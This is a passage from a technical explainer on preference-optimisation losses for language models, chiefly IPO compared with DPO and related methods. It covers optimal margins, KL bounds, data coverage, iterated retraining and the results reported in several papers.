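When the two responses differ in length, averaging changes more than the strength of regularisation. The proof that single labels are enough still works if we replace each response's log-ratio by its average per token. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = n_y\left(\frac{p^*(y \succ \mu)}{\tau} + k\right)$$

where $n_y$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and the constant $k$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With sums, the factor $n_y$ is absent and the formula is the ΨPO optimum. With averages, two responses with the same average win rate can end up with very different probabilities. If one is ten times as long as the other, its log-ratio to the reference is ten times as large, whether training has made it more probable or less. The averaged loss may still be a sensible way to train a model, but it doesn't optimise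 the objective from which Azar and colleagues derived IPO.

#### What does TRL document now?

Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page describes the IPO option in one sentence about the identity transform and no longer specifies whether the loss uses sums or averages. A separate option, `sigmoid_norm`, applies the logistic loss to log-probabilities divided by the number of tokens. A developer might therefore reasonably, but perhaps wrongly, assume that the IPO option uses sums.

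We can check whether IPO uses sums or averages with a statistic that TRL records, the average difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, which is $\tau h$. If IPO uses sums, this should level off near 0.5 on the training pairs. If it uses averages, the target for 200-token responses is 100, so the statistic will probably pass 0.5 and keep rising.

Another page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists settings for reproducing each paper. For IPO it gives a batch size of 90 and a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, and leaves $\tau$ at the library's default. That learning rate comes from Azar and colleagues' three-response experiments. It is 10,000 times the $10^{-6}$ the same page lists for DPO, and would almost certainly ruin a language model. The older page gives the target gap as $1/\tau$, which is double Azar and colleagues' $1/(2\tau)$.

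A benchmark score for "IPO at $\tau = 0.1$" could therefore come from a model trained toward a total margin of 5, 10, or in the hundreds. A reader would need to know which version produced a low score before treating it as evidence against the squared loss.

### How much of the difference comes from the loss?

The choice between the squared and logistic losses probably makes very little difference to the best model each can produce. Tang and colleagues found nearly the same quality at the same KL divergence for six losses, and their PaLM-2 comparison on human labels was also close to even. In the online experiments of Calandriello and colleagues, DPO and IPO behaved similarly at small $\tau$. Differences in $\tau$, the learning rate and the length of the run could easily produce larger gaps than those between well-tuned losses in these comparisons.

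The choice of loss matters more when training goes on for too long. In the runs of Agarwal and colleagues, IPO lasted through roughly seven passes over the data, while DPO collapsed in about two. IPO also declined less than DPO in the Pythia runs at equal $\tau$. A developer who stopped DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse, but the usual training statistics may not show when to stop. Stopping in time reliably therefore requires generating text and judging it throughout the run. IPO makes these checks less urgent, provided its target is small enough for the policy to reach.

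All of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. The T5 models had under a billion parameters and the largest Pythia model had 6.9 billion. Both sets of experiments mainly used short summaries. Larger models were less prone to over-optimisation in the Pythia runs, so IPO's advantage might shrink with scale. It might grow with longer responses, because the margin can build up over more tokens.

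## What does the squared loss give up?

IPO's most serious weakness is that its loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, while the KL penalty in the ΨPO objective covers the whole policy. A model can therefore fit every training pair perfectly and still be far from the reference. IPO also sets the same target margin for every pair, penalizes margins above that target, and can leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. DPO shares several of these faults, so they are often better reasons to use a real KL penalty than to use the logistic loss.

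### A bounded margin is not a bounded divergence

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, and nobody compares $c$ with anything. At $\tau = 0.25$ the IPO target for the margin of $a$ over $b$ is 2. Here are two policies that reach it:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Margin of $a$ over $b$ | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
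| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy D | 0.70 | 0.095 | 0.205 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Policy E | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.958 | 2 | 1.39 |

Both policies have zero IPO loss, apart from rounding. But policy E has almost stopped producing the response that every rater preferred, and nearly always produces one that no rater has judged.

Azar and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix. Their reference policy is uniform over three responses, and $\mu$ assigns probability 1/2 to each of the first two and 0 to the third. Any policy with the right ratio between the first two probabilities minimises the loss, so there are infinitely many solutions. Their uniqueness theorem excludes this case by requiring $\mu$ to give positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce.

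No win rate for $c$ makes policy E optimal under the ΨPO objective. The objective rewards $c$ according to how often it would beat a response drawn from $\mu$, and that win rate is unknown here. If $\mu$ produces $a$ and $b$ half the time each, the optimal policy produces $c$ from 2% of the time, when $c$ always loses, to 54% of the time, when it always wins. Policy D is optimal if $c$ wins 62% of the time.

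The KL penalty also limits how far the optimal policy can move. The reference policy is itself a candidate with no penalty, so the optimal policy must gain at least as much in average win rate as it pays in penalty. Win rates can't rise by more than 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{1}{\tau}$$

A low IPO loss on the training pairs does not guarantee that the policy's KL divergence from the reference stays within the limit. If the reference gives some unseen response a log-probability of −40, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on that response has a KL divergence of about 40, four times the limit at $\tau = 0.1$.

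Azar and colleagues argue that a policy should stay close to the reference on responses without data, and they criticise DPO for not ensuring this. But the squared loss also doesn't ensure it for a response that appears in no pair.

IPO might still reach the ΨPO optimum because of the path that training takes. If each response has a separate score, gradient descent from the reference raises the score of $a$, lowers that of $b$ and leaves $c$ alone. The resulting probabilities are 76%, 10% and 14%, which happens to be the ΨPO optimum if $c$ would win half its comparisons. A language model has no separate score for $c$, so updates on $a$ and $b$ also change the probability of $c$, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found when they trained a small recurrent network on a single pair.

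#### Coverage is a matter of degree

The uniqueness theorem needs only a positive probability for every response, however small. In practice a tiny probability is almost as bad as zero. Suppose that $c$ makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and that its log-ratio to the reference is off by $e$ while $a$ and $b$ keep their optimal margin. The population loss $L$ then exceeds its minimum by

$$2\,\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)\,e^2$$

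If training stops within 0.001 of the minimum loss and $c$ makes up 1% of $\mu$, the log-ratio of $c$ can be off by at most 0.22. If $c$ makes up one part in a million, the error can be as large as 22, so the probability of $c$ relative to the other responses could be wrong by a factor of several billion.

Fixing this requires data on the responses the policy is likely to produce. More labels on the same pairs wouldn't help, because the loss would still depend only on the margins of those pairs. One remedy is to add the KL penalty back and estimate it from the policy's own samples, which means generating text during training. Another is to draw the pairs from the current policy, which makes IPO's squared-margin term act like the KL penalty. But $\mu$ then changes as training proceeds, and the IPO optimum depends on $\mu$.

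### The optimum depends on who wrote the responses

The IPO margins depend on $\mu$ even under Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues show that when preferences follow a consistent order, shifting $\mu$ towards the better responses can widen the margin between two responses. It does so for pairs near the top of the order when there are a few well-separated good responses and a long tail of bad ones.

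In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best response's margin over the second was wider when the worst response was rare. A developer who tunes $\tau$ on pairs from a weak model may therefore get a more concentrated policy after switching to pairs from a stronger one, even with $\tau$ unchanged. The ranking can change too. Chen and colleagues prove that for some preferences with a clear majority order over three or more responses, the choice of $\mu$ can put the best response in any position except last.

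#### Repeated retraining

Developers often train in rounds. The current model writes the next set of responses, and it sometimes becomes the next reference policy as well. Chen and colleagues model this with two settings. A share $\lambda$ of the responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference for the next round mixes the log-probabilities of the current policy, with weight $\alpha$, and those of a fixed base policy. If each round reaches the IPO optimum, then

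$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha \log \pi_t(y) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu_t)}{\tau} + \text{constant}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, each policy becomes the next reference. If every rater prefers the same one of two responses and $\tau = 0.1$, each round adds 5 to the margin, which reaches 50 after ten rounds. IPO limits how much the margin can grow in each round, but the total can grow without limit as rounds are added. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry-type order and $\alpha = 1$, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the best response for any $\tau$.

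Keeping some weight on the fixed base policy prevents complete collapse. If the process settles, $\pi_{t+1}$ equals $\pi_t$, and the equation becomes

$$\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu)}{\tau(1-\alpha)} + \text{constant}$$

This is the ordinary IPO optimum with $\tau(1-\alpha)$ in place of $\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a nominal $\tau$ of 0.1 therefore acts like 0.01, and the largest possible margin rises from 10 to 100.

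Under cyclic preferences, the process may never settle. Suppose that $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability $1/2 + m$, and that the base policy and the fixed source of responses are both uniform. The uniform policy is then a resting point, but Chen and colleagues show that it is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

For responses that win 80% of the time, $m$ is 0.3. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a fixed reference ($\alpha = 0$), the left-hand side is $3\lambda^2$. If the current policy generates all the responses ($\lambda = 1$), the left-hand side is 3 and the policy keeps oscillating. If the fixed source supplies half of them ($\lambda = 0.5$), it is 0.75, and a policy that starts near uniform returns to uniform.

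They also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2} \big\rVert < 1$$

Here $P$ is the table of preference probabilities, and the double bars denote its largest singular value after subtracting 1/2 from every entry. In the cyclic example, this guarantees convergence at $\alpha = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$ only when $\lambda$ is below 0.38. The guarantee is of little use for large sets of responses. If all raters agree on a strict ranking of 1,000 responses, the singular value is about 318. To get the guarantee, a developer who samples only from the current policy would then need $\tau$ above 159, even with a fixed reference.

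To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked a quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 4,924 tables with a consistent order and 118 with cycles. They applied the update 3,000 times to each table. On the cyclic tables, average oscillation grew with $\alpha$ and with $\lambda/\tau$. On the ordered ones, raising either value pushed the policy towards a single response.

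These results come from the formula rather than from training runs, so they leave out the effects of a network's shared weights and finite training. Cyclic tables were rare, even though choosing the quality at random makes cycles more likely than a single consistent criterion would. Collapse onto one response is therefore probably the more realistic danger.

Chen and colleagues find the same kinds of behaviour in an iterated version of DPO, so switching to the logistic loss wouldn't avoid them. Keeping a fixed reference and mixing in responses from a fixed source would reduce both risks. But the policy would learn from fewer of its own responses, which were the remedy for poor coverage.

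### Every pair gets the same target

IPO sets a target margin of $1/(2\tau)$ for every training pair, whether the winner was slightly or much better. A single label doesn't contain that information. Suppose 55% of raters would prefer the first response in one isolated pair and 99% would in another. At $\tau = 0.1$ and with unlimited labels, the best IPO margins are 0.5 and 4.9. With one label per pair, each margin is either 5 or −5. The root-mean-square error relative to the best margin is about 5 on the close pair and about 1 on the clear one.

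The margin can still reflect how strong a preference is when the network can't tell pairs apart, because IPO then averages over them. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of long and short responses, the margin settles at 3 if the longer response wins 80 pairs and at 0.5 if it wins 55.

Averaging also measures how many raters prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Every rater might prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to a fatal dose. Both preferences are unanimous, so IPO gives each pair a margin of 5 at $\tau = 0.1$ if the pairs are isolated, even with unlimited labels. DPO doesn't separate these cases either, since both of its optimal margins are infinite.

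An estimate of the preference probability from several raters or a preference model can replace the label, as in the online experiments of Calandriello and colleagues. The close pair and the clear pair then get different targets. But each target is only as accurate as the estimate, and it still doesn't reflect how much worse a fatal dose is than a spelling mistake.

### Margins far above the target

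When the target is 5, the squared loss penalizes a margin of 20 as much as a margin of −10. This helps keep the model close to the reference, but a pair the model already ranks correctly can hold back its progress on other pairs.

Suppose again that training can only make responses longer or shorter, so the margin on a pair is a weight $\theta$ times the difference in length. In 99 pairs the chosen response is one unit longer, and in one pair it is 20 units longer. All the labels agree that longer is better, and every pair has a target of 5. The squared loss is lowest at

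$$\theta = 5 \times \frac{99 + 20}{99 + 20^2} \approx 1.2$$

The 99 ordinary pairs therefore get a margin of 1.2 instead of 5, because a larger weight would push the unusual pair's margin, already 24, even further above its target. Under the logistic loss, a larger weight would always reduce the unusual pair's loss.

Now suppose that the label on the unusual pair is wrong. The best weight under the squared loss falls to 0.8. Under the logistic loss at $\tau = 0.1$, the best weight falls from infinity to about 14, so the ordinary pairs keep a wide margin. The difference comes from how strongly each loss reacts to a mislabelled pair. If the model correctly favours the response marked as rejected by a margin of $h$, the pull in the wrong direction is

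$$2h + \frac{1}{\tau} \quad \text{(squared)}, \qquad \tau\,\sigma(\tau h) \quad \text{(logistic)}$$

The logistic pull cannot exceed $\tau$, but the squared pull grows without limit. The losses differ in scale, so the table gives each pull as a multiple of its value at the start of training, with $\tau = 0.1$.

| Margin in the correct direction | Squared loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
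| 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 11 | 2.0 |

In practice, IPO's target reduces the damage, because most margins should stay near or below 5 at this $\tau$. If the model pools many similar pairs and a tenth of the labels are wrong, the margin settles at 4 instead of 5, and it keeps the right sign as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

The risk is greater for pairs whose margins change unusually strongly in an update. Pairs with long responses are likely examples, because the margin sums changes over every token. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens would reduce this effect, but it would also change the target and the objective.

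The truncated squared loss that Tang and colleagues tested solves half of the problem by removing the penalty on margins above the target, apparently without moving the policy further from the reference. In the length example, $\theta$ can rise to 5 and the unusual pair can reach a margin of 100 without any loss. But a mislabelled pair is below its target, where the truncated loss has the same gradient as IPO.

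### A finite target can leave the ranking wrong

A model with zero IPO loss can still favour the rejected response, as in the earlier pair at $\tau = 1$. This can also happen at smaller $\tau$. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$ and the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than the chosen one. IPO raises the chosen response's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected one's, so it is still 3 lower. The odds in favour of the rejected response fall from about 3,000 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

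*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* states the general condition. Zero IPO loss on a pair guarantees the wrong ranking if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} < -\frac{1}{2\tau}$$

Reference models often start with the wrong ranking. On test pairs from the helpful-and-harmless dialogues, the paper finds that 14 open models gave the chosen response the higher probability only 45.5% to 46.7% of the time. This is partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. With probabilities averaged per token, the same models scored between 49.5% and 52.9%, still close to chance.

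In theory DPO has an advantage here. On a pair with one label it never stops widening the margin, so it eventually overcomes any deficit. If the reference puts the chosen response behind by $c$, the ranking becomes correct once the DPO loss on that pair falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\tau c)$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, this is 0.37 for a deficit of 8, which training can easily reach from the starting loss of 0.69. For a deficit of 50 it is 0.007, so the loss on the pair has to fall almost to zero.

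In practice, DPO corrects few rankings before it overfits. One experiment in the paper trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for five epochs on the same dialogues. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because DPO widened the margins on pairs that were already right. A developer who stops training at that point would therefore give up much of DPO's theoretical advantage over IPO.

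The same gap appears in finished models. On AlpacaFarm pairs with votes from four raters, four open models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. With perfect optimisation, they would have ranked 93% to 99% correctly at the median of five values of $\tau$. Calculating that ideal required treating unanimous votes as 99.9% agreement, because the optimal margin would otherwise be infinite. IPO would need no such adjustment, but its finite target could leave more of those pairs ranked wrongly.

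The paper suggests two remedies for IPO, a larger margin or a separate margin for each pair. Overcoming a deficit of 8 requires a $\tau$ below 0.0625, which also raises the target margin on every pair that the reference already ranks correctly. A separate margin for each pair avoids this, but it requires the largest changes where the reference disagrees most strongly with the label, and with only one label per pair, some of those labels will be wrong.

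A more radical fix is to drop the reference model from the loss, so that zero loss always means a correct ranking. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, this gave slightly worse results than standard IPO.

The remaining wrong rankings may not do much harm. The paper doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In its DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. So a model that corrects more rankings can write worse answers. For IPO, an uncorrected ranking may just mean that regularisation worked as intended and kept weak evidence from outweighing a strong prior.

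### Good and bad prompts get the same push

Measuring the target from the reference model also causes a problem when that model is good on some prompts and bad on others. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO and IPO can't improve a model on the bad prompts without making it worse on the good ones. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) develops the same argument and tests more losses.

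Their theorem compares the trained policy with an ideal policy on two sets of prompts: good prompts, where the reference is already ideal, and bad prompts, where it is far from ideal. The theorem covers every loss that depends on the policy only through a difference like the margin and that, as this difference grows, never falls again once it has started to rise. DPO and IPO are both included. Under mild assumptions about the labels, any such loss that brings the policy closer to the ideal on the bad prompts moves it away from the ideal on the good ones.

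An example with two prompts shows why. Each prompt has two responses, and 80% of raters prefer the first. Suppose the ideal policy matches the raters and produces the first response 80% of the time. The reference policy does this on the good prompt but produces the first response only 20% of the time on the bad prompt. The raters' preferences are the same on both prompts, so each loss has the same target margin on both. The table shows the resulting policies, assuming unlimited labels and that each loss is fully minimized.

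| Margin | $\tau$ for IPO | $\tau$ for DPO | First response, bad prompt | First response, good prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 4.6 | 25% | 84% |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 1 | 50% | 94% |
| 2.77 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 80% | 98.5% |

Completely repairing the bad prompt raises the first response's probability on the good prompt to 98.5%. Switching from the logistic to the squared loss changes only the value of $\tau$ that produces a given margin here.

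Whether the last entry is a failure depends on what the developer wants. For a factual question, giving the better answer 98.5% of the time is an improvement on 80%, and the RLHF objective would reward it. For a story idea, the developer might want to keep some of the variety in people's tastes. Hu and colleagues favour matching the raters and use this ideal to design their own loss, although their theorem allows any ideal that leaves some randomness.

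They also argue that as $\tau$ approaches zero, IPO puts all its probability on the most preferred response instead of matching the raters' preferences, and that DPO does the same if the labels on each pair are mixed. IPO is slightly better than DPO on this criterion, because when each pair has a single label, it still moves smoothly between the reference policy and that extreme as $\tau$ changes.

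#### How well do the experiments support the argument?

The results of the small experiments match the theory. With three responses, an ideal policy that gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a regularisation strength of $10^{-5}$, DPO and IPO both converged to a single response. The new loss, called TYPO in 2024 and developed into EXPO in 2025, recovered the ideal policy. In a test with one good and one bad prompt, DPO and IPO moved away from the ideal on the good prompt as $\tau$ fell, and improved on the reference for the bad prompt only when $\tau$ was small enough. The new loss improved results on the bad prompt while preserving them on the good one over a wide range of settings.

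EXPO does this by comparing the labels with the policy's own probabilities instead of with the policy's change from the reference. On a good prompt the policy already predicts the raters' preferences, so on average the labels don't push it to change. This only works if the labels reflect disagreement between raters across the data. If the model can memorise a single label for each pair, training has the same effect as if the raters were unanimous, even on a good prompt.

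The evidence from language models is less direct. In both papers, Pythia-2.8B trained on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues had a higher win rate against the chosen responses with the new loss than with DPO or IPO, as judged by GPT-4. But an overall win rate doesn't show whether DPO or IPO damaged answers that were already good. Testing the theorem on a language model would require sorting the prompts by the quality of the reference model's answers before training, then measuring each group separately.

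Hu and colleagues add that early stopping and weight decay, like a network's limited expressiveness, can break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a small test, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two trained policies were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew. The derivation of IPO also assumes that the policy can take any form. A restricted network that minimises the IPO loss may therefore not reach the best ΨPO policy available to it, even if the training pairs cover every response.

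## What other ways are there to bound the margin?

A pair with a single label has a finite optimal margin under label smoothing, regression onto a reward gap, and one recent method based on uncertainty estimates. The hinge loss stops widening the margin at a threshold. Most other proposals, including robust DPO and nearly all the recent methods that adjust the loss pair by pair, change how strongly the loss widens the margin but leave the optimal margin infinite. Drawing fresh responses during training changes the sampling distribution $\mu$ instead of the loss. It gives IPO better control of the KL divergence but doesn't cap DPO's margin.

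### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$. Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed it for preference pairs in a technical note in 2023, under the name conservative DPO. The loss on one pair is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log\big(1+e^{-\tau h}\big) + \varepsilon\log\big(1+e^{\tau h}\big)$$

If a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of raters prefer the chosen response in a pair, the margin that minimizes the expected DPO loss is $\mathrm{logit}(1-\varepsilon)/\tau$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this margin is about 22, and doubling $\tau$ halves it.

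At $\varepsilon = 0.38$, the smoothed loss has about the same optimal margin on a single label as IPO, which is 5 at $\tau = 0.1$. Above the optimum, the smoothed loss has a slope of at most $\varepsilon\tau$, while IPO's slope grows with the distance, so one pair far above its target can't dominate training as it can under IPO's squared loss.

Smoothing doesn't recover the true preferences, though. If some labels really are wrong, the recorded preferences are already closer to an even split than the true ones, and smoothing moves them closer still. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects in the opposite direction:

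$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log\big(1+e^{-\tau h}\big) - \varepsilon\log\big(1+e^{\tau h}\big)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, this loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the correct labels. But the minus sign removes any optimum on a pair with one label. The slope is

$$-\frac{\tau}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\tau h) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(\tau h)\Big]$$

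which is negative everywhere and doesn't even approach zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the push never falls below a fifth of its initial strength. Under plain gradient descent the margin would eventually grow in proportion to training time, not to its logarithm as under DPO.

When a pair has many labels, robust DPO has a finite optimum only if each response's share of the recorded labels is above $\varepsilon$. The table shows the optimal margins at $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

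| Recorded labels for the first response | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 | ∞ |
| 100% | ∞ | 22.0 | ∞ |

Label smoothing, the bounded method, did worst in the one direct comparison here. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for two epochs at $\tau = 0.01$. They gave label smoothing and robust DPO the true flip rate. They then used a reward model to compare each policy's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. The average win rate was 36.8% for label smoothing, 40.7% for DPO and 45.3% for robust DPO.

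That is weak evidence against bounding the margin, because the margins may never have grown large enough for the bound to matter. At $\tau = 0.01$, the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of 220 for a flip rate of 10% and 85 for 30%. Smoothing also makes the initial gradient smaller than DPO's, while robust DPO makes it larger, so the smoothed policies may have ranked lower only because they needed more training.

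Robust DPO is less accurate than DPO when the labels are clean. In simulations with no flipped labels, Luo and colleagues found a relative error of 0.445 in its estimated weights, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

### The hinge loss

SLiC's loss on one pair is $\max(0,\,1-\tau h)$. According to Calandriello and colleagues, the original 2023 version did not compare the policy with a reference, and a later version added this comparison as regularisation. When a pair has one label, the loss stops pushing the margin $h$ up once it reaches $1/\tau$, or 10 at $\tau = 0.1$, and never pushes it back down.

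When raters disagree, the optimum is a single point, but it says nothing about how strongly they disagree. If a fraction $p$ prefer the first response, the slope of the average loss between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$ is

$$\tau\,(1-2p)$$

This is negative whenever more than half the raters prefer the first response, so the margin grows to $1/\tau$. Past that point, only the minority's labels contribute to the loss, and they reduce the margin. At $\tau = 0.1$, the best margin is 10 whether 51% or 99% of raters agree, while IPO's would be 0.1 and 4.9. The hinge loss in effect takes a majority vote on each pair, and more labels only make that vote more reliable.

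In Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation tests, an online version of SLiC performed about as well as online DPO, winning 50.7% of comparisons, but it won 39.2% against online IPO. SLiC also behaved much like DPO in the earlier Pythia runs.

### Regression onto a reward gap

A developer who has a reward model can use its scores to set a target for each pair. The loss is

$$\Big(\tau h - \big[r(y) - r(y')\big]\Big)^2$$

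and it is zero when $h = (r(y)-r(y'))/\tau$, the margin of the optimal RLHF policy for that reward. At $\tau = 0.1$, a score difference of 0.2 gives a target of 2, and a difference of 3 gives a target of 30.

These targets are always consistent. The gap between $a$ and $c$ is the sum of the gaps between $a$ and $b$ and between $b$ and $c$, so a flexible enough policy can meet all three. IPO sets the same target for every pair, so no policy can meet all three targets for three ranked responses. The loss also doesn't require the pair to be labeled, so the developer can include responses that no rater has seen, provided the reward model is reliable on them.

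Fisch and colleagues call their version reward distillation. They train a reward model on the preference data and then fit the policy's implicit rewards to it. To allow for errors in the reward model, they also train against a family of reward models instead of a single one. They report that this makes the policy more robust when the preference data differ from the conditions in which people use the policy. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B in 2024 with its own method, reward-aware preference optimization, which multiplies the reward gap by an adjustable factor and allows error measures other than squared error. The optimal margin is then the adjusted gap divided by $\tau$.

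REBEL, an algorithm from 2024, repeats the regression with fresh responses in each round and measures log-ratios from the previous round's policy, so the bound applies only within a single round. If the reward stays the same, a score difference of 3 adds 30 to the margin in every round at $\tau = 0.1$, and the total reaches 300 after ten rounds. Adding a penalty to the reward when the policy moves away from the original reference policy would stop this growth.

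Regression fixes the target before the policy trains, so training the policy for longer doesn't widen the optimal margin. The target may still be wrong, because the score differences depend on when the reward model stopped training, as in two-stage RLHF. If training the reward model further doubled every score difference, every target would double too, as it would if $\tau$ were halved.

### A stronger penalty

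Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared preference optimization in 2024. They keep the logistic loss but derive it from a different penalty. Let $z(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. To the KL divergence they add the chi-squared divergence,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z(y)-1)^2\big]$$

which grows much faster when the policy makes a rare response common. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

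$$r(y) = \tau\,\phi\big(z(y)\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

With the KL penalty alone, $\phi(z)$ would be $\log z$. The link between probabilities and rewards has gained the term $z$, and the loss follows as before:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tau\,\phi(z_w) - \tau\,\phi(z_l)\Big)$$

The extra term heavily penalizes large increases in probability. Suppose the reference gives the better of two responses a probability of one in a million, its score is 1.386 higher than the other's, and $\tau = 0.1$. The optimal policy produces the better response 51% of the time under the KL penalty, but only roughly once in 80,000 times under the combined penalty, which is about twelve times the reference probability.

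For two responses that are equally common under the reference, the optimal margin falls only from 13.9 to about 11.9. The drop is small because, although neither response can more than double its probability, the policy can still make the rejected one very rare. The new link also doesn't give a single label a finite optimum, since $\log z_l$ can fall without limit. Huang and colleagues bound the push separately by clipping the difference inside the logistic function at twice the largest possible score, beyond which the loss is flat.

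In return they get a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one good policy, instead of every policy that training might reach. Coverage of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ is measured by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that the reference produces 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. With $n$ pairs and a suitable $\tau$, the trained policy's average true score is below that of $\pi^*$ by at most on the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$, so four times as much data halves this bound. The guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, pairs drawn from the reference policy and a policy class that contains the optimum. The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest score, so it is more useful for understanding which coverage matters than for predicting how a particular model will perform.

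### Fresh responses from the current policy

Online IPO leaves the squared loss as it is and draws both responses from the policy as it trains. A separate preference model supplies the probability $p$ that the first response wins. In the expanded form given earlier, the loss on a pair, averaged over the two possible labels, is

$$-(2p-1)\,h + \tau h^2$$

where $h$ is the margin of the first response over the second. Because both responses are independent samples from the policy, many terms in the expected gradient cancel. What remains is proportional to the gradient for maximising

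$$p^*(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. As Tang and colleagues also found, the squared-margin penalty now acts as a KL penalty. A policy that had moved nearly all its probability to an unseen response, as policy E did earlier, would now sample that response and pay for it.

#### A game between two policies

The same expression describes a player in a game. Each of two players chooses a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that its response beats the opponent's, minus $\tau$ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus $\tau$ times the opponent's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the policy at which online IPO comes to rest is the equilibrium of this game. It satisfies

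$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p^*(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

so it is the best reply to itself.

Win rates still lie between 0 and 1, so no optimal margin exceeds $1/\tau$, but the margins now depend on which responses the policy itself produces. In the earlier example of three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, with $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, IPO with a uniform sampling distribution sets both margins between neighbours to 2.0. Online IPO ends up producing the best response 89% of the time, so most comparisons are against that response. The margin of the best response over the second widens to 2.3, and the margin of the second over the worst narrows to 1.6.

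This need not bring back the oscillation on cyclic preferences, which arose when the policy jumped all the way to a new IPO optimum in each round. In the symmetric cycle of three responses, a policy near uniform that takes small steps spirals inwards, because the win rates only push it around the equilibrium while the KL penalty pulls it towards the reference.

Training on fresh responses doesn't cap DPO's margin in the same way. Calandriello and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF optimum is still a stationary point of online DPO. The margin on a pair at that point is still $\mathrm{logit}(p)/\tau$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

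The comparison used article summaries, with the best checkpoint and $\tau$ chosen for each method before training it with three random seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO and 79.1% against a reinforcement learning baseline. This is a clearer win for the squared loss than most offline comparisons show. But DPO's optimum on these pairs was also finite, so infinite margins from unanimous labels can't explain the result.

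#### Mixing in the reference policy

IPO-MD draws responses from a blend of the current policy and the reference instead. With a weight $\rho$ on the reference, the blend is proportional to

$$\pi(y)^{1-\rho}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\rho}$$

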